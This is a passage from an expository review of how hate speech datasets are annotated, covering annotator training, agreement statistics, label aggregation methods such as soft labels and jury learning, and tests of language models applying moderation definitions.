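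A pilot round tests the guidelines as well as the annotators. In the pilot for *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026), six annotators independently sorted 500 hateful posts by type. They then discussed their disagreements, many of which were about the boundary between stereotypes and misinformation. The team turned what they decided into written rules before labelling the rest.

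During the main work, annotators label posts independently, and supervisors check that they are paying attention. Only about 0.3% of the tweets in Tonneau's random samples were hateful, or about seven in a batch of 2,500. An annotator could label the whole batch "not hateful" without reading it and be right 99.7% of the time. The researchers therefore hid four known examples in each batch, two of them hateful, and sent the batch back if the annotator missed any. This check finds missed hate but not harmless tweets wrongly flagged as hateful. Annotators who get a batch back may also become quicker to flag borderline tweets.

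The team then deals with disagreements between annotators. In *An Expert Annotated Dataset for the Detection of Online Misogyny* (Guest, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), a doctoral researcher who had developed the categories led weekly meetings with the six annotators. They discussed every post they had labelled differently until they agreed, even if they had only highlighted different words. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that only 8 used meetings, while 48 used a simple majority vote and 27 used extra annotators.

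Standards can also drift over a long project, as annotators gain experience and the guidelines change. At the end of their project, Vidgen and colleagues had an expert review all the labels in one go to make them consistent. Supervisors can detect drift earlier by slipping previously labeled posts into new batches and comparing the new labels with the old ones.

### Why the agreement figures cannot be ranked

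Four projects with trained annotators report similar agreement.

| Project | Annotators | What they labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vidgen and colleagues | four weeks of training, two per entry | 26,550 Reddit entries in six categories, about 80% neutral | kappa 0.58 |
| Guest and colleagues | six, two or three per entry | about 6,400 Reddit entries, misogynistic or not, about a tenth misogynistic | kappa 0.48 |
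| Atil and colleagues | six students, three rounds of training | 11,498 texts from earlier datasets, toxic or not, 48% toxic | alpha 0.56 |
| Tonneau and colleagues | 36 screened native speakers, three per tweet | 540,000 tweets in three categories, very few hateful | kappa 0.50 |

The projects differ in their categories, in how common toxic posts are and in what the annotators saw, so comparing them doesn't establish that four weeks of training works better than weekly meetings. Vidgen's annotators, for example, read whole conversations. Someone who missed an abusive comment early on would also miss later comments that were abusive only because they supported it, so one oversight could lower agreement several times.

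Agreement varied more within Tonneau's project than between the four projects. Under the same guidelines, kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish. It was 0.42 for the general English sample and 0.64 for tweets from the United States. The annotators also checked some of the tweets for scams and adult content. They agreed more than 97% of the time on both, but average kappa across languages was 0.71 for adult content and 0.25 for scams, which are rare and harder to recognise.

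The choice of measure matters too. Rahman and colleagues report that their crowd workers agreed on 72% of labels, which gave a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.16. The same labels score 0.58 on AC1, a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet that uses a different estimate of chance agreement. With two labels, kappa takes chance agreement to be the probability that two labels drawn at random are the same, and AC1 takes it to be the probability that they differ. The published figures imply that about 21% of the labels were "hateful", so two random labels would match 67% of the time and differ 33% of the time:

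kappa = (0.72 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.16

AC1 = (0.72 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.58

A reader who ignored the names of the measures could think that these crowd workers agreed as well as Vidgen's trained annotators did.

### Activists and crowd workers

A fairer comparison gives the same posts to different kinds of annotator. Waseem (2016) did this in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, with feminist and anti-racism activists as experts and crowd workers as amateurs. The crowd workers labelled more tweets as hate speech than the activists did. Chance and colleagues, who cite the experiment, add that both groups had been trained, so training did not remove the difference.

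The crowd's majority vote agreed only weakly with the activists' labels. Agreement was much higher on tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous, which suggests that crowds can label clear cases reliably. Classifiers trained on the activists' labels outperformed those trained on the crowd's.

That last result does not prove that the activists were right, because a classifier learns consistent labels more easily and can score well by reproducing a narrow standard that the activists happened to share. Their labels also did not prevent bias against African American English.

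Crowd workers are not always stricter than experienced annotators. Guest and colleagues point out that the crowd workers who labeled the Davidson data tended to call racist and homophobic tweets hate speech but sexist ones only offensive. Experience doesn't make sexism easy to label, though. When Waseem and Hovy had an outside annotator review their labels, 85% of the disagreements were about sexism.

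### Few tests of training itself

None of the four projects in the table compared its annotators with a similar untrained group, so we can't tell from their agreement figures how much the training helped. Nath and colleagues didn't make this comparison either. Their annotators reached an average kappa of about 0.915 after the pilot, which is impressive for new posts and five categories. But every post was already known to be hateful, so the annotators never had to decide whether a post was hateful, which is the question people disagree on most. Nath and colleagues also published no agreement figure from before the discussion to compare with the later one.

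Researchers more often compare agreement before and after a discussion. The results can look dramatic, but they usually come from the same people revising the same labels. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) is unusual because it also reports what happened on new material. Three annotators first labelled 50 sentences from reviews of scientific papers. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.55, and the two who agreed most had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74. They then discussed how to tell an assertive tone from an emotional one. They agreed, among other rules, that a word is assertive rather than toxic if it fits none of the listed kinds of emotive comment and the criticism would be weaker without it.

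After the discussion, kappa for the three annotators rose to 0.63, and the two who agreed most reached 0.83. Those two then labelled 300 new sentences, and their kappa was only 0.60 until they discussed those sentences too, when it rose to 0.92. The discussions clearly helped them agree on the sentences they discussed, but there is no sign that the first discussion helped them agree on later ones.

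This is weak evidence against training. Fifty sentences are too few to estimate kappa precisely, the new sentences may have been harder, and a pair chosen for its high score will tend to do worse next time. But it shows why a kappa calculated after discussion should not count as evidence that annotators have learned a shared standard.

Controlled experiments have tested instructions more than training. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, detailed guidelines raised kappa to 0.78, but the annotators did not practise with feedback or discuss posts. Sap and colleagues came closest to testing bias-awareness instruction when they told workers about a tweet's dialect or its author's likely race, but nobody tested whether the effect lasted. Tonneau and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others in which human moderators and software silenced people who described encounters with racism,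 and reframed guidelines showed promise as a remedy.

A proper test of training would randomly assign annotators to guidelines alone, guidelines with practice and feedback, or guidelines with group discussion. Every group would then label the same new posts, with some of the posts labeled a few weeks later. Dataset makers have good reasons to train annotators, but because there are so few such tests, they have little basis for deciding how long training should last or what it should contain.

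### Mistakes that training can correct

Training is most likely to help when an annotator has misunderstood a rule. Guest and colleagues limited their counter-speech category to comments that challenge earlier misogyny in the same thread, but annotators at first also applied it to comments that simply supported women. The annotators used the label less over the first few weeks, presumably because they were learning the difference.

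Annotators can also learn vocabulary. On some misogynistic forums, "Stacy" is a contemptuous name for an attractive woman the writer considers out of reach. Guest's team labelled 45 uses of "Stacy" and "Stacies" together as misogynistic, slightly more than the 43 uses of "b\*\*\*\*", the most common single term. A crowd worker who had never seen the word "Stacy" used this way would probably take it for somebody's name. In Vidgen and colleagues' Reddit data, people use "orange man bad" to mock Donald Trump's opponents, although it looks like an attack on Trump.

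Supervision reduces carelessness, which can cause many labeling mistakes. Vidgen and colleagues cite an earlier study of prejudice against East Asians in which annotation mistakes accounted for 27% of a classifier's apparent errors. Crowd projects can catch some of these mistakes without training anyone. Rahman and colleagues asked workers whether a tweet contained hateful language, whom it targeted, and then whether it was hateful. They discarded the 5.5% of tweets for which the last answer contradicted the earlier ones. Some workers still marked pornography as hateful after the researchers rewrote the guidelines to prevent this, a mistake that a trainer might have noticed and corrected.

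### Disagreements that training leaves

Practice can't give annotators information they don't see. In Vidgen and colleagues' dataset, 25% to 32% of the abusive labels, depending on the category, relied on earlier comments in the conversation.

Disagreements about a post's severity are also hard to remove through training. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that, of 950 HateXplain test posts on which annotators disagreed, 405 divided them only between "hate speech" and "offensive". The paper interprets this as a sign that people set the boundary in different places. Careless errors could produce a similar pattern, because "offensive" lies between "hate speech" and "normal", and annotators can mistake an offensive post for either. But if the disagreement is about values, a trainer can end it only by telling annotators which boundary to use.

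Some comments can reasonably be read in more than one way, as the annotators for Schouten and colleagues found. Training annotators to choose one reading would raise agreement by discarding information.

Training cannot fix a bad rule, such as one that counts every slur as hateful, because better-trained annotators apply it more faithfully. The categories have to change instead. Vidgen and colleagues gave non-hateful slurs their own category, and it had the highest agreement of any, with a kappa of 0.75.

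That figure does not show that annotators agree about reclaimed language, because most Reddit comments contain no slur and annotators could easily agree that the category did not apply. Agreement was far lower in the study by Chance and colleagues, where every post contained a slur.

### Agreement or conformity

Discussion can correct a mistake, but annotators can also give in to the person leading it. That person often wrote the guidelines and trained the annotators, and may decide whether they keep their jobs. Kappa rises by the same amount whether an annotator changes a label because of a good argument or to please the trainer.

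Either explanation could apply to Guest and colleagues' counter-speech labels. Annotators originally gave this label 188 times, to 149 entries, but only ten cases were left after the meetings. One annotator had given 39% of the original labels and evidently had a broader idea of counter-speech than the others.

Most of these labels would have been in doubt even without a meeting. If each annotator gave the label at most once per entry, no more than 39 of the 149 entries can have received it from two or more people. At least 110 received it from only one annotator, while colleagues who read the same entry chose something else. However, ten is well below 39, so the meetings may also have overturned labels on which two people had independently agreed. The gradual fall in counter-speech labels may mean that annotators learned the definition, or that they learned the facilitator would reject the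 label.

A single expert who reviews the labels has even more influence. In the project by Tonneau and colleagues, the first author checked every tweet that at least one annotator had labelled hateful and could correct its label. This kept the labels in line with Twitter's policy across eight languages, but it made one person's reading of that policy decisive. The review could also remove only mistaken "hateful" labels, so it couldn't find hateful tweets that all three annotators had missed.

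Annotators of a prescriptive dataset are meant to conform to some degree. The danger is that they conform to a standard that exists only in the trainer's head. If a team writes each decision into the guidelines, outsiders can examine the standard and a new team can follow it. The annotators' agreement would be much more convincing if a second team with the same guidelines but a different trainer produced similar labels.

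Dataset makers can also make deference to senior colleagues less likely and easier to detect. They can ask annotators to write down their reasons before the meeting, let the most junior speak first and have everyone relabel in private afterwards. Keeping the original labels, as Guest and colleagues did in a second published dataset, lets others check whose view usually won. A senior annotator who wins nearly every dispute may be right more often, but someone from outside the team should check a sample of those disputes.

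For a descriptive dataset, annotators should not try to reach a consensus. They can still explain their reasons to one another, as *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* recommends.

### Reading abuse all day

Trained annotators read far more abuse than a crowd worker who labels a few dozen posts. In Tonneau's project, each person labelled 45,000 tweets, though few were hateful. *Annotating Online Misogyny* (Jensen, 2021) describes a Danish team that spent ten months sorting through abusive posts.

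Rahman and colleagues knew of no research on what frequent exposure to hate speech does to annotators. They cite reports of nightmares among people who labelled news articles for the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets. They also cite studies that link repeated exposure to hate speech with low self-esteem and symptoms of trauma.

Harm to annotators matters in itself and may also change their labels. Someone who has read hundreds of threats may stop noticing insults. This would fit Kumar and colleagues' finding that people who had witnessed abuse of others were less likely to call comments toxic. Distressed annotators may also skim comments or quit. If members of the target group find the work hardest and quit first, the team loses the people most likely to recognise subtle abuse.

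Losing annotators weakens a dataset. Atil's team recruited six students of different backgrounds to get a range of views, but only three were still available for the last task, marking the toxic words in each text. These three also rechecked the earlier toxicity labels and settled the ones they thought wrong by majority vote, so only half the original annotators had the final say on those labels.

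Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators well above the living wage, including for training and meetings, and held weekly group meetings and regular one-to-one talks. They also offered counselling, which nobody used, perhaps because annotators didn't need it or were reluctant to ask an employer for it. Shorter shifts and a mix of abusive and harmless posts would reduce exposure without requiring anyone to ask for help. Supervisors could also compare labels from the start and end of a shift to see whether tiredness was changing them.

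### Experts, crowds and target groups

The best choice of annotator depends on what the labels are for. A small trained team suits a detailed policy that people need time to learn. Its main weakness is that it represents very few people. Tonneau's dataset has 1.6 million labels, but only three people labelled each sample, so all the Arabic labels reflect the judgement of the same three annotators and one reviewer. Labelling more tweets would make the estimates more precise but would not add another point of view.

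Training also takes time, which limits how many posts can be labelled. Guest and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers could have labelled a larger dataset. Theirs contains only about 700 misogynistic labels, and the best classifier they trained on it found half of the misogynistic entries in the test set. They preferred fewer, more careful labels because misogyny is often subtle. For blatant threats, the money would probably be better spent on labelling more posts.

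Crowd workers are more useful for measuring opinion, because they can include thousands of people of different ages, politics and experience. Training them would defeat the purpose by teaching them the researchers' view, but they still need clear questions and attention checks.

Members of a target group can have knowledge that general crowds and academic experts lack. In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna and colleagues found that outsiders sometimes missed harm that members saw. But members also disagree with one another, and Chance and colleagues argue that neither merging all labels nor simply dividing annotators into members and outsiders captures this variety.

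These roles can be combined. A platform that wants to enforce a rule on hate speech could ask several members of each target group to criticise the draft, have a trained team apply the final version, and send disputed posts about a group to its members. The dataset's makers would have to report who did what so that other researchers could judge it. Most datasets don't include this information. Of the 135 in the survey by Wang and colleagues, 78 report nothing about annotators' demographics, and only seven mention whether the annotators had experience with the subject, social media or online abuse.

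## What is lost when several labels become one

Most dataset makers merge the labels for each post into one gold label, whether they hired crowd workers, trained a small team or recruited members of target groups. The table applies four common merging methods to a post that two annotators labelled "hateful" and one labelled "offensive".

| Method | Result for this post | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
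| Majority vote | "hateful" | one label is right, and annotators make mistakes independently |
| Dropping disputed posts | the post leaves the dataset | disputed posts are mistakes, or too unusual to matter |
| Expert tie-break | whichever label the expert chooses | the expert knows the right answer |
| Averaging | 1.67, if "normal" is 0, "offensive" 1 and "hateful" 2 | the labels lie on one scale with equal steps |

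Majority voting works well against careless mistakes, because annotators rarely make the same one on the same post. But when several annotators share a prejudice, or have never seen a particular insult, they make the same mistake and outvote anyone who doesn't.

Voting can also make labels inconsistent, as Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) point out in *Dealing with Disagreements*. Different people label different posts, so two posts with the same insulting phrase can get opposite gold labels even if every annotator is consistent. A classifier then has to learn from contradictory examples.

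Averaging has its own oddity. If one annotator chooses "normal" and another "hateful", their average is "offensive", which neither of them chose.

Dropping disputed posts removes the difficult cases. Dehghan, Sen and Yanikoglu (2025), in *Dealing with Annotator Disagreement in Hate Speech Classification*, tested the effect on 11,021 Turkish tweets about subjects such as refugees, ethnic minorities and LGBTQ+ people, each labelled by three annotators. They trained a classifier to separate hateful from harmless tweets, using only tweets on which all three annotators agreed. Its F1 was 88.0 out of 100 on test tweets that also had full agreement, but 73.2 on a broader test set that included tweets with a clear majority. Classifiers that were also trained on disputed tweets scored between 81 and 84 on the broader set. A team that dropped disputed posts from both training and testing would report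 the score of 88.0 without learning that its classifier did much worse on the broader set.

Annotators could tick several of six categories, numbered from 0 (no hate speech) to 5 (threats), so some tweets had no clear majority. Dehghan and colleagues settled these ties by taking the lowest tied category (which favours the writer), the highest (which favours the target), the rounded average or a random one. The scores are too close to show which method is best, and neither test set included the tied tweets.

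The final label also depends on how votes are counted. Under the simple two-class formula, an annotator who ticked two kinds of hate speech cast two votes for "hateful", enough to tie with two colleagues who found no hate speech. A weighted version divided each annotator's vote by the number of categories they ticked.

### How a vote repeats the make-up of the pool

Suppose that a pool of annotators is 80% group A and 20% group B, and that 20% of A and 90% of B find a certain post toxic. A random annotator calls it toxic with probability

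0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34

The majority label of three random annotators is "toxic" if two or all three of them choose it:

3 × 0.34² × 0.66 + 0.34³ ≈ 0.27

The same calculation for other panels gives very different results.

| Panel | Chance that the majority label is "toxic" |
|---|---|
| 3 random annotators | 27% |
| 5 random annotators | 22% |
| 25 random annotators | 5% |
| 3 from group A | 10% |
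| 3 from group B | 97% |

Adding annotators from the same pool reduces chance error. Two panels of three would give this post the same label 61% of the time, and two panels of 25 would do so about 91% of the time. The larger panels agree more often because they almost always choose group A's answer, so their more repeatable labels rarely reflect group B's view.

The calculation doesn't show which group is right. The vote discards knowledge if the post contains an insult that only group B recognises, or a point of view if both groups understand the post but disagree about whether it counts as toxic. In both cases the gold label is "not toxic", the same as for a post that nobody found toxic.

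A majority vote may overrule the group a post is about. Dehghan and colleagues cite an example from Fleisig and others in which seven people judge the statement "women should just stay in the kitchen". Four men find it inoffensive, while one man and both women find it offensive, so the statement is labelled inoffensive by four votes to three.

### Disputed posts in HateXplain

Disputed posts are common in real datasets. According to *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, published in June 2026, the three crowd workers who labelled each HateXplain post disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. In 42.6% of the disputed test posts, they were split only between "hate speech" and "offensive". That share would be a third if disputes were spread evenly over the three possible pairs of labels. Annotators disagreed on 67.9% of the posts that most of them labelled "offensive", but on only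 35.5% of those that most labelled "normal".

The researchers trained BERT on the majority labels. The model predicted the gold label for 80.1% of the test posts on which annotators had agreed, but for only 57.9% of the disputed ones. Its overall accuracy of 69.1% does not show this gap.

Part of the gap comes from the test labels. Suppose 60% of all possible annotators would call a post hateful and 40% would call it offensive. The majority label from three random annotators would be "hateful" only 65% of the time. Even a classifier that always predicted the more common view would therefore miss the gold label on about a third of such posts, so 57.9% is closer to the best possible score than it looks.

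It is harder to establish why the annotators disagreed. HateXplain's annotators also marked the words that justified their labels, and the researchers compared these words for pairs of annotators who split between "hate speech" and "offensive". In 58.2% of the pairs, more than half of the words marked by either person were marked by both. They apparently noticed the same insult and differed over how serious it was. However, a careless annotator can also mark an obvious slur and choose the wrong label. The workshop abstract of *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* attributes the splits to values rather than error, but the full paper acknowledges that three labels per post are too few to tell the two apart.

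### Training on soft labels

The simplest alternative to a single label is a soft label. If two annotators choose "hate speech" and one chooses "offensive", the soft label is 0.67 for "hate speech", 0.33 for "offensive" and 0 for "normal". During training, the model adjusts its predictions to reduce a penalty, commonly the cross-entropy:

loss = −Σ qₖ log pₖ

Here qₖ is the share of annotators who chose label k, and pₖ is the probability the model gives it. With a majority label, q is 1 for "hate speech" and 0 for the other labels, so the penalty is lowest when the model gives "hate speech" 100%. With the soft label, the penalty is lowest when the model gives "hate speech" 67% and "offensive" 33%.

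On HateXplain, soft labels made almost no difference to accuracy. The model trained on them was right on 57.7% of disputed posts, compared with 57.9% for the model trained on majority labels, and overall accuracy was 69.1% for both. This is partly because accuracy against majority labels counts only the label with the highest probability. "Hate speech" comes first in both versions of the example, so a model gets no credit for recognising that a third of annotators disagreed.

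Soft labels made the model less confident when it was wrong. On posts where annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive", its average confidence in wrong predictions was 65%, compared with 71% for the model trained on majority labels. This is useful only if the model stayed confident when it was right. The study reports confidence only for errors, so the model may have become less confident in all its predictions.

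In a master's thesis, *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning*, Van Raalte (2024) used an older kind of neural network on two sets of tweets. Soft labels reduced two measures of bias against demographic groups of annotators, but again did not improve overall performance.

A soft label shows how many annotators disagreed, but not who they were. A large panel drawn from the pool of groups A and B would give the example post a soft label of 34% toxic. A post that 34% of each group found toxic would get the same label.

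### One output per annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept that information by training a model to predict each annotator's label separately. BERT first turns a post into a list of 768 numbers. A small output layer for each annotator then predicts that person's label from the list. The penalty for a post is a sum over the annotators who labelled it:

loss for post i = Σⱼ loss(label by annotator j, prediction for annotator j)

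Every label helps train the shared part of the model, while each output layer learns from one person's labels. The model predicts how each annotator would label a new post, including annotators who never saw a similar one. Its users can then take a vote among these predictions or combine them in another way.

The researchers tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, 27,665 posts from Gab, each labelled by about three of 18 annotators. A vote of the 18 predictions reached an F1 of 59.5 against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on those labels directly. Training took about 22 minutes instead of 20. The model can also estimate how much annotators would disagree about a post:

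disagreement = (number of "hateful" predictions × number of "not hateful" predictions) / (number of annotators)²

The result is 0 if the predictions are unanimous and 0.25 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.049 when the model's vote was correct and 0.170 when the vote was wrong, so a platform could send posts with a high value to a human moderator.

This method needs many labels from each person. The 18 Gab annotators had labelled 4,807 posts each on average. The HateXplain study tried the same approach with 106 annotators, who needed only 50 training posts each to qualify. Accuracy fell to 54.5% on disputed posts, and from 45.4% to 24.5% on those with a majority for "offensive". The researchers averaged all 106 predictions for each post, which merged the annotators' views again after the model had learned them separately.

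*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces the number of outputs by grouping annotators who tend to agree. Across several datasets, this did better than both majority labels and a separate model for each annotator, and it took less compute than the separate models.

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the third Learning With Disagreements task, a competition in which 15 teams predicted soft labels, individual annotators' labels or both. The 2023 edition included hate speech and misogyny, but the 2025 data covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and logical inference, so the newer results apply to toxic speech only by analogy.

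The three best systems overall predicted individual labels first and then merged them into soft labels. The second-placed team, Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*), gave a large language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other items. Such examples helped the winning system a great deal and demographic details hardly helped it, but a smaller model from another team performed better when given annotators' nationality and ethnicity.

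Predicting individual annotators' labels remained difficult. On the irony data, the winning system got 28.9% of these labels wrong, compared with 31.6% for a baseline that always chose the most common label. No other team did significantly better than that baseline. Predicting the overall split was easier, and seven teams beat the equivalent baseline. Every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test how well the systems could predict a new annotator's labels.

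### Choosing a jury

If a model can predict each annotator's label, the person who runs it can decide whose labels should count. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) lets that person fill twelve jury seats, for example with six women and six men, or with extra Black jurors for comments about race. Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained the system on Kumar and colleagues' survey data, in which ratings run from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).

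For each new comment, the system draws many juries that match the specification. It predicts every juror's rating, averages the twelve ratings in each jury, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict, so that a few badly predicted jurors don't decide the result. A verdict above 1 means "toxic".

The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict. Let pₖ be the number of seats that group k holds now, pₖ* the number it would hold on the new jury, and sₖ the predicted rating for that group. To turn "not toxic" into "toxic", the program minimises

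Σ (pₖ − pₖ*)², subject to Σ pₖ* = 12 and Σ pₖ*sₖ / 12 > 1

Suppose the predicted rating is 0.5 for group A and 2 for group B, and a comment is classed as toxic only if the jury's average is above 1. A twelve-member jury with two members of B averages 0.75, so the comment is not toxic. With four members of B the average is exactly 1, and the comment is still not toxic. With five the average is 1.125, and the comment is toxic. Anyone who runs the classifier can see how much the result depends on who is on the jury.

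A standard classifier's predictions differed from individual ratings by 0.90 points on average. A version of the jury system that used only annotators' demographic groups reduced the error to 0.81, and the full version, which also learned from individuals' earlier ratings, reduced it to 0.61. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12, the highest for any racial group the researchers reported, to 0.65.

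Gordon and colleagues also recruited 18 moderators from Discord and Reddit and analysed the juries that 16 of them designed. These juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's annotator pool, and they changed 14% of the classifications. Nobody established whether the changes were improvements. A model also predicted the jurors' ratings, so a user who gives four seats to Black women gets estimates of how they would rate a new comment, not their considered opinions of it.

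### Estimating each annotator's severity

Annotators may also disagree because some are stricter overall than others. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, tried to separate how hateful a comment is from how readily an annotator calls comments hateful. For their dataset, Measuring Hate Speech, 11,143 crowd workers rated a total of 50,070 comments, answering ten questions about each comment they saw, such as whether it was insulting or called for violence.

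The researchers used a Rasch model, a statistical method that is also used to grade exams fairly when some examiners are stricter than others:

log(pₖ / pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator chooses answer k over the next milder answer. On the right, θ is how hateful the comment is, and δ is how hateful a comment must be to get a "yes" to the question, which is higher for genocide than for disrespect. α is the annotator's severity, and τₖ is the extra step needed to reach answer k.

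An annotator with high severity gives low hatefulness ratings, just as a severe examiner gives low marks. If θ − δ − τₖ is 1, an annotator with a severity of 0 chooses the more hateful of the two answers 73% of the time, and one with a severity of 2 chooses it 27%. The model predicts that these two people will disagree, so Kennedy and colleagues want annotators to be consistent with themselves and do not treat a low kappa as a fault.

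To compare workers who saw different comments, the researchers took six of each worker's 26 comments from a shared reference set. They also removed workers whose answers fitted the model badly. This filters out people who click at random, but it could also remove someone with unusual but sincere views.

A Rasch model gives each annotator a single severity, which is a strong simplification. Sap and colleagues found that conservatives rated swearing as more offensive than liberals did but anti-Black posts as less racist. The model would describe an annotator with this pattern as moderately strict about both.

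Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, added a term to the formula that adjusts an annotator's severity for each target group. They applied it to nine language models acting as annotators, all of which flagged hate more readily than the median human. Of the 126 adjustments, 82 were statistically significant. All nine models flagged hate in comments about Muslims more readily than their overall severity predicted.

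The comment scores still depend on who the annotators are. The model measures each annotator's severity relative to the others, so if 80% of them belong to group A, the average standard is close to group A's. Someone also has to decide how high a comment's score must be before a platform removes it.

### Reweighting an unrepresentative pool

Survey researchers have long corrected for samples that don't match the population, by giving more weight to people from underrepresented groups. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply this to annotators:

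weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the annotators

Suppose a platform's users are half group A and half group B, while the annotators are still 80% A. The weights are 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for A and 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 for B. Only their ratio matters, so PAIR would keep one copy of each label from A and make four of each label from B. The example post would go from 34% toxic to 55%, making toxic the majority label.

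Eckman and colleagues tested PAIR in a simulation with 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled. They invented two equally common types of person, one less likely and one more likely than average to call a tweet offensive. The training data had six labels per tweet from the first type and three from the second, so PAIR copied each label from the second type once. They then measured the average gap between a model's predicted probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of the tweet's original annotators who had called it offensive.

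For offensive language, copying made this gap about as small as with a representative pool of annotators. F1 hardly changed, so a team that looked only at F1 would have missed both the problem and the correction. For hate speech, which was rarer, PAIR did not improve the probabilities overall. It did seem to help on difficult tweets, those that 40% to 60% of annotators had called hate speech.

The simulation suits PAIR, because an annotator's type was the only systematic cause of disagreement and the researchers knew it exactly. People who build real datasets usually know only annotators' demographics, which often predict labels poorly. Copying labels also adds no new opinions. By a standard rule from survey statistics, the nine weighted annotators give about as precise an estimate as eight equally weighted ones, even though the file contains twelve labels. If one of the copied labels was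 a careless mistake, it now counts twice.

### When a moderator has to decide

Researchers can take a majority vote from individual labels, but they can't tell from the majority label alone who was outvoted. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues therefore ask dataset makers to publish each annotator's labels, anonymously and with consent. Dataset makers need to take care to protect anonymity when there are few annotators, because the labels can reveal a good deal about a person's beliefs.

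A moderator, however, has to remove a post or leave it up, and knowing that 34% of annotators find it toxic doesn't settle which to do. If the platform enforces one written rule, some of those annotators may have misapplied it. Gordon and colleagues see the need to decide as a reason to choose openly whose views count, since taking a majority vote also favors some views, those of the largest group in the annotator pool.

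Soft labels can still help a platform decide which posts to remove. Suppose the platform considers leaving up a toxic post twice as bad as removing a harmless one. If it treats the share of annotators who called a post toxic as the probability that the post is toxic, it should remove every post above one third. It would therefore remove the example post, at 34%, although the majority label is "not toxic".

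A harder objection is that keeping every label preserves annotators' errors along with their values. If three annotators each give the wrong label 15% of the time through carelessness, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them will call a plainly harmless post toxic. Many harmless posts would then look disputed. A model with one output per annotator can average out random mistakes if it has enough labels from each person, but it will learn a consistent prejudice just as well as a considered opinion. If an annotator always rates attacks on Black people as harmless, those ratings stay in the data as one more perspective, and whoever uses the model has to decide whether to count them.

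Most datasets also have too few labels per post to measure how annotators split. With three annotators, the share who choose "toxic" can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Estimating the example post's true share of 34% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 86 annotators. At the 17 cents a label that Rahman and colleagues paid, labeling that one post would cost almost $15.

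Having only a few labels per post matters less for training than for testing. A model trains on thousands of posts, so much of the chance variation averages out. In testing, a system can predict the true split among annotators and still score badly against three labels. Dataset makers with a limited budget could therefore collect a few labels for each training post and several dozen for each post in a small test set.

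## When a language model applies the guidelines

Dataset makers who can't afford dozens of human labels per post can have a language model label posts instead. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 label German TikTok comments using the same guidelines, word for word. The workers cost about 8 cents a label and the model about a tenth of a cent. The value of such labels depends on whether a model applies the guidelines or a concept of hate speech it learned in training.

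### How a policy becomes a prompt

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) builds each prompt, the text the model receives, from an instruction, the policy and the post. The model returns a label and the probability of a violation. A platform can change the policy by editing its text, without collecting new labels. *CoPE* (2025) describes a small model built to apply whatever policy a developer writes, in less than a fifth of a second per post.

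ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the answer to whether a post breaks a policy. It reports a violation if "Yes" gets at least half. An ambiguous policy can leave the correct label unclear. Chance and Chang point out that ShieldGemma's hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur fits both clauses, so either label could be justified under the policy.

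Researchers can also ask a model for its reasons. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) had models quote policy passages to support each decision, which lets a person check whether the passages fit the post. But the models quoted the passages after deciding, so the passages may not have influenced the decision.

Human labels remain the standard for testing all these systems. A model tested against its own labels would score 100%, and testing it against another model's labels could miss mistakes that both models make. Human labels have errors and biases too, but they are the only evidence of how people read a post.

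### Two definitions and two wordings

The obvious way to check whether a model uses a definition is to change the definition and count how many labels change. But some labels also change when only the wording does. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, separated the two effects for six concepts. For hate speech, they worked as follows:

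1. They drew 600 online comments at random from a public dataset.
2. They wrote one prompt for each of four published definitions, including those of Waseem and Hovy, Davidson and colleagues, and Founta and colleagues. The rest of the prompt stayed the same.
3. They rewrote one of the definitions twice in other words, without changing its requirements.
4. A model labelled every comment with all six prompts. It could answer "include", "exclude" or "indeterminate".
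5. For each of the six pairs of definitions, they calculated the share of comments that got different labels. The average is the definition sensitivity.
6. They did the same for the three pairs of wordings of one definition. This average, the paraphrase floor, is the amount of change that wording alone produces.

| Model | Labels changed by a new definition | Labels changed by a new wording |
|---|---|---|
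| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.9% | 1.4% |

A new definition changed about twice as many labels as a new wording, so the models were using the definitions to some extent. If both had changed the same number of labels, the labels would probably have come from the models' existing concept of hate speech.

The percentages are small because random comments are rarely hateful. No model labelled more than 3.3% of them as hate speech under any definition. But the choice of definition made a large relative difference. Gemma labelled about 2 of the 600 comments hateful under one definition and about 17 under another.

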